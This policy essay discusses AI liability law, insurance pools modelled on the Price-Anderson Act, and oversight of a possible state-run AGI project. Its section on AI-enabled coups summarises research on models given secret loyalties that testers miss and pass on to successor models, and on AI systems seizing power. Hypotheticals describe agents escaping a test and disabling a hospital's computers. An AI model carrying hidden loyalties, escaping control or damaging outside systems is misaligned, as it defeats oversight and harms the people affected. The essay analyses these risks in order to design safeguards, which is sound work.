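Civil courts already consider whether a developer took reasonable steps when a victim sues for negligence. The victim has to show that the developer owed a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the damage. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand suggested comparing the cost of a precaution with the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. Suppose monitoring a group of agents would cost $2 million and prevent a 5 percent chance of $100 million in damage. The expected damage is $5 million, so a company that skipped the monitoring would be negligent under this test.

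Nobody has good estimates of such probabilities for frontier models, so judges will probably look at what other developers do. Arnold & Porter expects voluntary commitments to influence what counts as reasonable care over time, even for companies that never signed them. The Accord might therefore matter most in a lawsuit against a company that had no outside auditor when all its main rivals had one. But a low industry standard could also become the legal standard.

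Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. American courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. A victim would not have to prove what OpenAI's engineers should have done differently, which is very hard when all the evidence is inside the company. Strict liability also gives a developer a reason to run fewer dangerous tests, whereas negligence law only requires it to run each test carefully.

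The main objection to strict liability is that a developer might have to pay for crimes it could not have prevented, and would hold back useful models because most of their benefits go to other people. This objection is persuasive when a customer misuses a model, but much less so when the developer's own agents break into a hospital's systems during a test, because the company controls the test and gets most of the benefit. A reasonable law would apply strict liability to harm caused by a developer's own agents and negligence to misuse by others. Dean Ball's proposal to protect certified developers from lawsuits makes a similar distinction.

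Either rule would leave gaps. American courts often reject claims for purely financial losses when the defendant was careless but injured nobody and damaged no property. A shop that lost a week's sales because an AI agent disabled its payment company might recover nothing. A statute could fix this by listing the losses victims can claim.

### When the damage is greater than the company

Liability discourages risk only up to the amount a company can pay, a limitation economists call the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a developer has assets of $10 billion and runs a 1 percent chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. A safeguard that would remove the risk costs $300 million a year. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, so the safeguard is well worth buying. But the company can lose at most $10 billion, so its own expected loss is only $100 million a year. It would save money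 by doing without the safeguard, and if the disaster happened, victims would recover only 10 percent of their losses.

The largest developers are worth far more than $10 billion, but the worst disasters would also cost more. In 2020 the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. OpenAI's hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion is less than a tenth of that, and its shares would lose most of their value as soon as a court found the company responsible for a pandemic.

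Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed letting courts add punitive damages when an AI agent does modest damage in a way that could easily have been disastrous. These damages would reflect the larger risk, and the company would pay them while it still had the money. However, the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. For $1 million of actual harm, that would usually limit them to less than $10 million, which is tiny compared with a possible loss of $100 billion. A legislature could partly solve this problem by setting penalties for near misses by statute.

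Compulsory insurance would address the problem more directly. Suppose the law made the developer in the example buy $40 billion of cover. An insurer facing a 1 percent annual risk of paying the full amount would charge at least $400 million a year. The company would also still have its own $10 billion at stake, which adds an expected loss of $100 million a year. Going without the safeguard would then cost it at least $500 million a year, so it would spend the $300 million on the safeguard. This works only if the insurer can check that the safeguard is in place and lowers the premium when it is. If the insurer can't check, the company pays the same premium with or without the safeguard and has less reason to be careful than before.

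Insurers would struggle to provide an AI developer with $40 billion of cover. They have no long record of AI accidents on which to base prices, and one flaw in a popular model could produce thousands of claims on the same day. Cyber insurance worldwide brings in roughly $15 billion a year in premiums, and some American insurers have started to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. A law that immediately required $40 billion of private cover would probably act as a ban, at least for smaller developers.

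### How the Price-Anderson Act divides the cost of a nuclear accident

Congress met the same difficulty with nuclear power. Private companies would not build reactors in the 1950s if one accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would not cover the whole risk. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the industry's liability and spread the cost. It now works in three layers:

1. Each large reactor's operator buys $500 million of private insurance.
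2. If that runs out, the operators of all the country's large reactors, about 95 of them, each owe up to roughly $160 million per reactor, payable in yearly installments.
3. Beyond that total of about $16 billion, the operators owe nothing more, and Congress has promised to consider whatever further compensation is necessary.

In a serious accident, operators also give up most of their legal defenses, so victims do not have to prove negligence. The system has paid only modest claims so far. Insurers paid about $71 million after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979.

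The shared second layer is the cleverest part because it makes each operator pay for the others' mistakes. After Three Mile Island, the operators set up an institute through which they inspect one another's plants, partly because they knew another accident anywhere would hurt them all. AI developers are now much less involved in one another's safety. They might share information about dangerous behavior more readily if a rival's disaster would cost each of them billions.

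The cap is the weakest part. Critics call it a subsidy, since operators do not pay for the risk of damage above $16 billion and so have less reason to prevent it. But removing the cap would not necessarily make the company pay. Japanese law put no limit on what the operator of the Fukushima plant owed after the 2011 disaster. Compensation has since passed 10 trillion yen, several times the American pool. The operator could not have raised the money alone, so the government provided financing and took majority control of the company in 2012.

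A version for AI would also have far fewer contributors. If the six signatories of the Accord each promised $10 billion after any member's accident, the pool would hold $60 billion. That would cover a very serious cyberattack, but it is less than 0.5 percent of Cutler and Summers's estimate of the cost of Covid-19. The damage from a nuclear accident also starts at a known plant, whereas victims of an AI-assisted epidemic might never establish whose model the culprit had used. Congress could let them claim from the pool without identifying the developer, and all members would share the cost. Careful companies would reasonably object to paying for careless ones unless each company's contribution rose with its own record of incidents.

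## Holding the government to account

A liability pool would make developers pay for their decisions, but it would not cover officials' decisions. When a government takes over a decision from a company, it also takes on the duty to answer for that decision. If the commerce secretary can halt a model, somebody must be able to ask the secretary why, judge the answer and act if it is inadequate.

Bovens's four-part test gives different results for different powers. In the Fable 5 suspension, the actor was clear because Lutnick gave the order, and the courts were available as a forum. But the explanation was missing. Anthropic received no written evidence, and the order ended before a judge could demand any. Officials have faced harder questioning when they tried to command access to a model. After the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, two courts examined the Pentagon's reasons,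 and one of them blocked much of what Hegseth had done.

In both cases a private company had the information, the money and the motive to challenge the government. A state that ran its own AGI project would have no such opponent. The project's director would answer to superiors in the executive branch and, mostly in secret, to a few members of Congress. An outsider who suspected abuse would probably have neither the evidence nor the legal standing to sue. The case for a government project therefore relies heavily on older restraints, such as elections, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders.

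### AI-enabled coups

AI could weaken the last of those restraints. In their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. Anyone who seizes power illegally needs many people to cooperate, including soldiers, police and officials.
2. Some of them may refuse, and leaders who expect refusals are less likely to try.
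3. AI systems will become able to do most of these people's work.
4. Whoever controls the systems could make them obey one person or a small group.
5. Nobody else would find out, or have comparable systems, in time to stop it.

Recent history supports the first two. On December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The special forces commander later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag lawmakers out. Within three hours of the declaration, 190 lawmakers had met and voted unanimously to end martial law. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues more broadly that a government cannot antagonize its police and army too much, and that the threat of mass protest forces it to listen to the public. The paper adds that with enough AI, a government might predict unrest and shut it down before it had any effect.

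It is very uncertain when the third premise will become true. AI systems can already do some of the work of hackers and intelligence analysts, but holding a city of ten million people still takes soldiers or a great many robots. A group that could disable its opponents' communications might need fewer soldiers, but it would still need some. AI could replace civil servants sooner, and this would matter almost as much to a president who wanted to ignore a court ruling, because the president would normally need officials to carry out the unlawful orders.

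Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways the fourth premise could come true. A head of state could openly have government systems trained to obey him instead of the law. Someone at a developer could give a model a secret loyalty that testers miss, and the model might pass it on to the successors it helps build. Or a few people could have exclusive use of a model far better than anyone else's. Stix and colleagues imagine the third happening inside a company, where an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to its next model. Leaving AGI to private developers would therefore not remove the danger.

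Training a model to refuse to help with a coup is a safeguard only if the plotters cannot retrain it, and the Pentagon has already treated trained refusals as a reason to blacklist a supplier. The risk that AI systems might seize power for themselves might deter a prudent plotter, but a reckless one would go ahead and make the outcome worse for everyone else.

The fifth premise offers the best chance of preventing a coup. If several companies have similar models, and Congress and the courts can use them too, a plotter gains much less from any one system. Davidson and his co-authors therefore want the armed forces to buy AI from several suppliers, and want no single person to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. They would also avoid a centralized project unless it proved necessary. The argument does not show that a coup is likely, but the precautions are a small burden compared with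 the harm a coup would do, and most of them would also help against ordinary abuses of power.

### A state that is too strong or too weak

Keeping the government weak might reduce the risk of a coup, but Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) warn in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* that a weak state is also dangerous. They build on the work of the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where state and society are roughly balanced in power. A state that is too strong becomes a "despotic Leviathan" that suppresses its people, while one that is too weak is an "absent Leviathan" that cannot keep order or protect anyone's rights.

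AGI could upset the balance in either direction. It could make society far more "legible", the political scientist James C. Scott's term for what a state can record and measure. Officials could then enforce every minor rule. In 2022 American regulators had Tesla recall driving software that rolled through stop signs at empty junctions, as it had learned to do from human drivers. Police usually overlook this when people do it, but continuous AI monitoring could end that tolerance. AI agents could also replace the civil servants who now judge when a rule should apply.

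Companies and individuals could use the same technology to hide money, invent identities and generate more activity than any agency could monitor. Organizations made up largely of AI agents might outcompete traditional institutions, including governments. A state that lost control in this way would have little power to hold a frontier developer accountable.

The theory has serious weaknesses. Nobody can measure the corridor or say where a country stands in it, so almost any outcome can fit the theory. Legislators therefore can't use it to judge whether a particular inspection power goes too far. It also groups voters and trillion-dollar companies together as "society". A developer that defies the government may be defending liberty or escaping the only body able to check it.

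Better technology does not automatically give a state more power. Bullock and colleagues cite a field study in which an AI system correctly identified fraudulent firms and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, yet the tax department still acted late and inconsistently. Stricter enforcement would not always be oppressive, either. American tax software now selects poor families for audit partly because their returns are simple enough for it to check, and a more capable system could also check the returns of the rich.

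The corridor is still a useful reminder that reducing one danger can create the other. A government needs enough expertise and authority to oversee the developers, and enough outside scrutiny to stop it from abusing that power.

### Safeguards for a state-run project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes what some of that scrutiny might look like if the US government ran AGI development itself, but takes no position on whether it should. Its safeguards are mainly against accidents and misuse, and it doesn't cover the concentration of power. A state project would still need those safeguards to work even if the project were secret, and even under a president who wanted to get around them.

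The most important check on the government would be a board of civilian technical experts with binding authority from Congress. The project would need the board's approval to train a model with more computing power than before or to use a new model internally. Before each step, the technical staff would have to present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the step is safe. Irreversible steps would need a supermajority. The president could halt training unilaterally, but the board would have the final say on whether to resume.

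Earlier boards had less power. The Interim Committee of 1945 only advised the president on atomic energy, and the four physicists who assisted it were not full members. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board can require the energy secretary to respond to its recommendations but not to accept them.

The new board could still function under secrecy, because its members would have the same access to data centers, staff and information as on-site contractors. A hostile president is a greater threat to the board than secrecy. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that the president nominate members and the Senate confirm them, as with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose binding powers are the closest precedent. In June 2025 President Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a member of that commission, and the Supreme Court has recently let Trump remove members of other independent agencies.

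Congress could write the law to limit the harm a president could do by removing board members. It could bar large training runs from starting while the board lacked a quorum, so a president who emptied the board would stop his own project. It could also allow at most three of the five members to come from one party, as on the nuclear safety board, and require four votes for approval. A president would then need the consent of at least one member from outside his party, although he might find a compliant independent.

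Internal audit is more fragile. Most federal agencies have an inspector general, who can demand records, issue subpoenas and take reports from whistleblowers. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that these offices have the expertise to judge AI risks, so she suggests a special inspector general for the project, like the one Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan. The defense secretary can legally block some audits on national security grounds, although Congress must be told. In January 2025 Trump fired about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge later ruled this illegal but did not reinstate them. The Government Accountability Office would be a safer auditor because it works for Congress, but it would need new staff and a clear legal right of access to the project.

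A separate risk-monitoring team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint. Its members would not choose the safety measures, so they would have less reason to defend them. Before the Challenger disaster, estimates of the chance of losing a space shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among NASA's managers. An independent team might have exposed that difference, but only if somebody outside management had seen its figures. The risk-monitoring team should send its estimates to Congress and the project's director at the same time. The estimates would still be rough guesses, as Hastings-Woodhouse concedes, because nobody has a reliable way to forecast such events.

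Finally, the board would limit how much authority AI systems could have over research and how much they could speed it up. If a project with 100 human reviewers began to work 30 times faster, it might need 3,000 reviewers to examine the results as thoroughly. Outsiders could not see whether a secret project was obeying these limits, and a president who feared that China was ahead would want to lift them. Auditors could at least check records of how much computing power the AI systems used for research.

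The limit matters for preventing coups as well as accidents, because people can refuse an order or report it. Hastings-Woodhouse would let even junior technical staff briefly halt a training run and would give them a protected way to dissent. Existing law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", but this could be hard to prove about a system that has not yet done harm. She would extend protection to anyone who reasonably believed that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. These measures would help little if AI systems had replaced most of the staff.

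### Courts, committees and suppliers

A new project would also face the ordinary checks on the executive, although secrecy weakens most of them. In 1948 an Air Force B-29 crashed in Georgia, and the widows of three civilian engineers sued. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, saying the aircraft had been testing secret equipment. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court accepted this without reading the report. The report, which became public decades later, described poor maintenance and revealed little about the equipment. Judges can avoid this mistake by reading such documents in private, but the decision does not require them to.

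Courts would dismiss many lawsuits over secret government uses of AI before deciding whether those uses were legal. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government would intercept their communications. People who suspected that a secret AI system was monitoring them would have the same difficulty. Congress could help by letting the project's board or inspector general take a dispute to a court that already handles classified cases.

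Prosecutors can investigate officials for crimes, but they work for the executive too. An October 2026 Justice Department memorandum lets the department's Super Intelligence Task Force ask them to notify it before they open an AI investigation or bring charges. According to National Law Review, this is not a formal approval requirement, but it tends to slow investigations. Notification could also give political appointees early warning of a case that might embarrass them.

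Members of Congress can see classified material by virtue of their office, but access alone does not make them effective overseers. In 2003 the White House briefed Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, and a handful of other members on a secret surveillance program. Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not evaluate the program without consulting staff. A committee overseeing AGI would need technical staff with security clearances and the right to bring them to every briefing.

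Competing suppliers may be one of the more durable checks on the government. A government that buys from several companies can't easily hide what its systems do from everybody who understands them, and Congress could use one company's model to examine another's work. The government can still punish a company that objects, as the supply-chain-risk designation showed, but it would be hard to punish all of them without losing the technology. A single state project would lack this check because it would have no competing suppliers.

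### What happened at the Atomic Energy Commission

The US Atomic Energy Commission shows what can go wrong when one agency develops a technology, promotes it and judges its safety. Congress created the commission in 1946 to take over the work of the Manhattan Project, and in 1954 it told the commission to encourage private nuclear power and to license the plants.

The commission was secretive from the start. An internal memo of 1947 told staff not to release documents about human radiation experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". A study for the commission in 1957 estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. In the mid-1960s an update put the possible toll for larger reactors as high as 45,000. The commission didn't publish the new estimate, and released the papers only in 1973 under threat of a lawsuit. These estimates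 were for worst cases and gave little indication of how probable an accident was, but the commission had an obvious reason to keep them from a public it was trying to persuade.

Congress was supposed to prevent this. Its 18-member Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had a legal right to know everything important that the commission did, and few committees have ever had so much access or power. But its members were among the strongest supporters of nuclear energy, and they often pressed the commission to build faster. Outsiders did more to check the commission. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission's approach made "a mockery" of a new environmental law, and in hearings that began the next year, critics revealed that some of the commission's own experts had doubts about emergency cooling systems.

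The 1974 split of the Atomic Energy Commission put the research and weapons work under a separate agency but did not immediately change attitudes. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, a presidential inquiry found that the old promotional outlook still influenced the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The weapons plants had no independent safety board until Congress created one in 1988.

A state AGI project would start with the same conflict of interest, so Congress should separate the regulator from the project at the outset, not 20 years later as it did with nuclear power. It should also avoid relying on a single committee whose members gain influence as the project grows.

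### Victims without a remedy

The Atomic Energy Commission also tested nuclear bombs in Nevada from 1951 and told people living downwind that they were in no danger. Many later developed cancer and sued. In *Allen v. United States*, a trial judge decided in 1984 that the government had been negligent in monitoring the fallout and warning people about it, but an appeals court overturned the decision three years later.

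The obstacle was sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue a government without its consent. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 allows many suits over ordinary negligence by federal employees, but not over a "discretionary function", a decision that involves judgment about policy. The appeals court put the commission's choices about safety and warnings in that category. Congress did not set up a compensation program until 1990, and the program at first paid each downwind victim $50,000.

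Suppose that agents from a federal AGI project escaped during a test and disabled a hospital's computers. The patients would argue that the project's staff had been careless. The government could reply that officials had weighed safety against speed and secrecy when they chose the precautions, and that the Federal Tort Claims Act protects such policy judgments from lawsuits. The Act also rules out strict liability, punitive damages and claims that arise in a foreign country, so a hospital in Toronto could probably recover nothing even if the facts were undisputed.

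Specific rules would improve the victims' chances. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed a suit by the family of a boy who had caught polio from a vaccine, because the family claimed that officials had approved the vaccine without data that the regulations required. Officials have no discretion to break a mandatory rule. If the AGI project's board required staff to disconnect agents from the internet during certain tests and they failed to do so, a victim could sue.

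The patients might try to sue the contractor instead, since the Act does not cover contractors' mistakes. They could then run into the government-contractor defense. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the father of a Marine who had drowned in a helicopter sued its manufacturer over an escape hatch that opened outward, against the pressure of the water. The Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect if three conditions hold:

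1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The contractor warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

If a contractor met all three, the patients might have nobody to sue. The defense fits AI models less well than helicopters, because officials can specify how to train a model but can't specify exactly what it will do. A court might find that no reasonably precise specifications covered the behavior that caused the harm, but victims should not have to depend on winning that argument. Congress could consent in advance to suits over the project's agents, or pay claims without proof of fault, as it has done for vaccine injuries since 1988.

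### What the new Congress has promised

According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will take over Congress on January 3, 2027, with at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They will also control the committees' subpoenas. ABC News' *Democrats take the House* (2026) reported that Robert Garcia, the senior Democrat on the House Oversight Committee, gave the advice to "lawyer up" on election night.

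Adam Smith, the expected chair of the House Armed Services Committee, wants more public testimony from senior defense officials and a revived investigations subcommittee, according to National Law Review's *Business Planning Regarding the Coming Congressional Investigations in 2027*. In the Senate, Maggie Hassan's homeland security staff are advertising for investigators and an adviser on AI security and safety. House Democrats are already investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family influenced his decisions about the company's exports. Representative Jim Himes promises that the House Intelligence Committee will pursue the export question "next year and beyond", in a statement collected in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026).

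Zoe Lofgren, who is likely to lead the House science committee, wants spending laws that leave agencies less freedom to withhold or divert money, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*. She wants them for scientific research grants, but Congress could also restrict spending on a state AGI project, for example by releasing money for each training run only after a safety board had approved it.

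Democrats disagree about who should do the work. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected speaker, has not ruled out a select committee on AI, but some incoming chairs are lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdictions. One committee could build expertise faster, though specialists may come to favor what they oversee, as happened with the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. In the meantime, members of both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to find out the causes of AI incidents and inform Congress, but a caucus cannot issue subpoenas.

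Congress will have difficulty getting answers from officials, because the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute people who defy Congress and seldom prosecutes members of its own administration. National Law Review's *Preparing for Congressional Oversight in the 120th Congress* warns that investigators may turn to companies, for which refusal is riskier. This could let officials escape scrutiny, but company records could also expose them. Anthropic, for example, presumably still has its records of what officials told it in June.

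Passing laws will be even harder. To override a veto, Democrats would need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan interest in several AI bills, but many of the proposals would give the executive branch more power through emergency orders, kill switches or a new federal agency. Democrats who support them would first give that power to an administration they have promised to investigate, so they have a strong reason to require court review and reports to Congress in the same bills.
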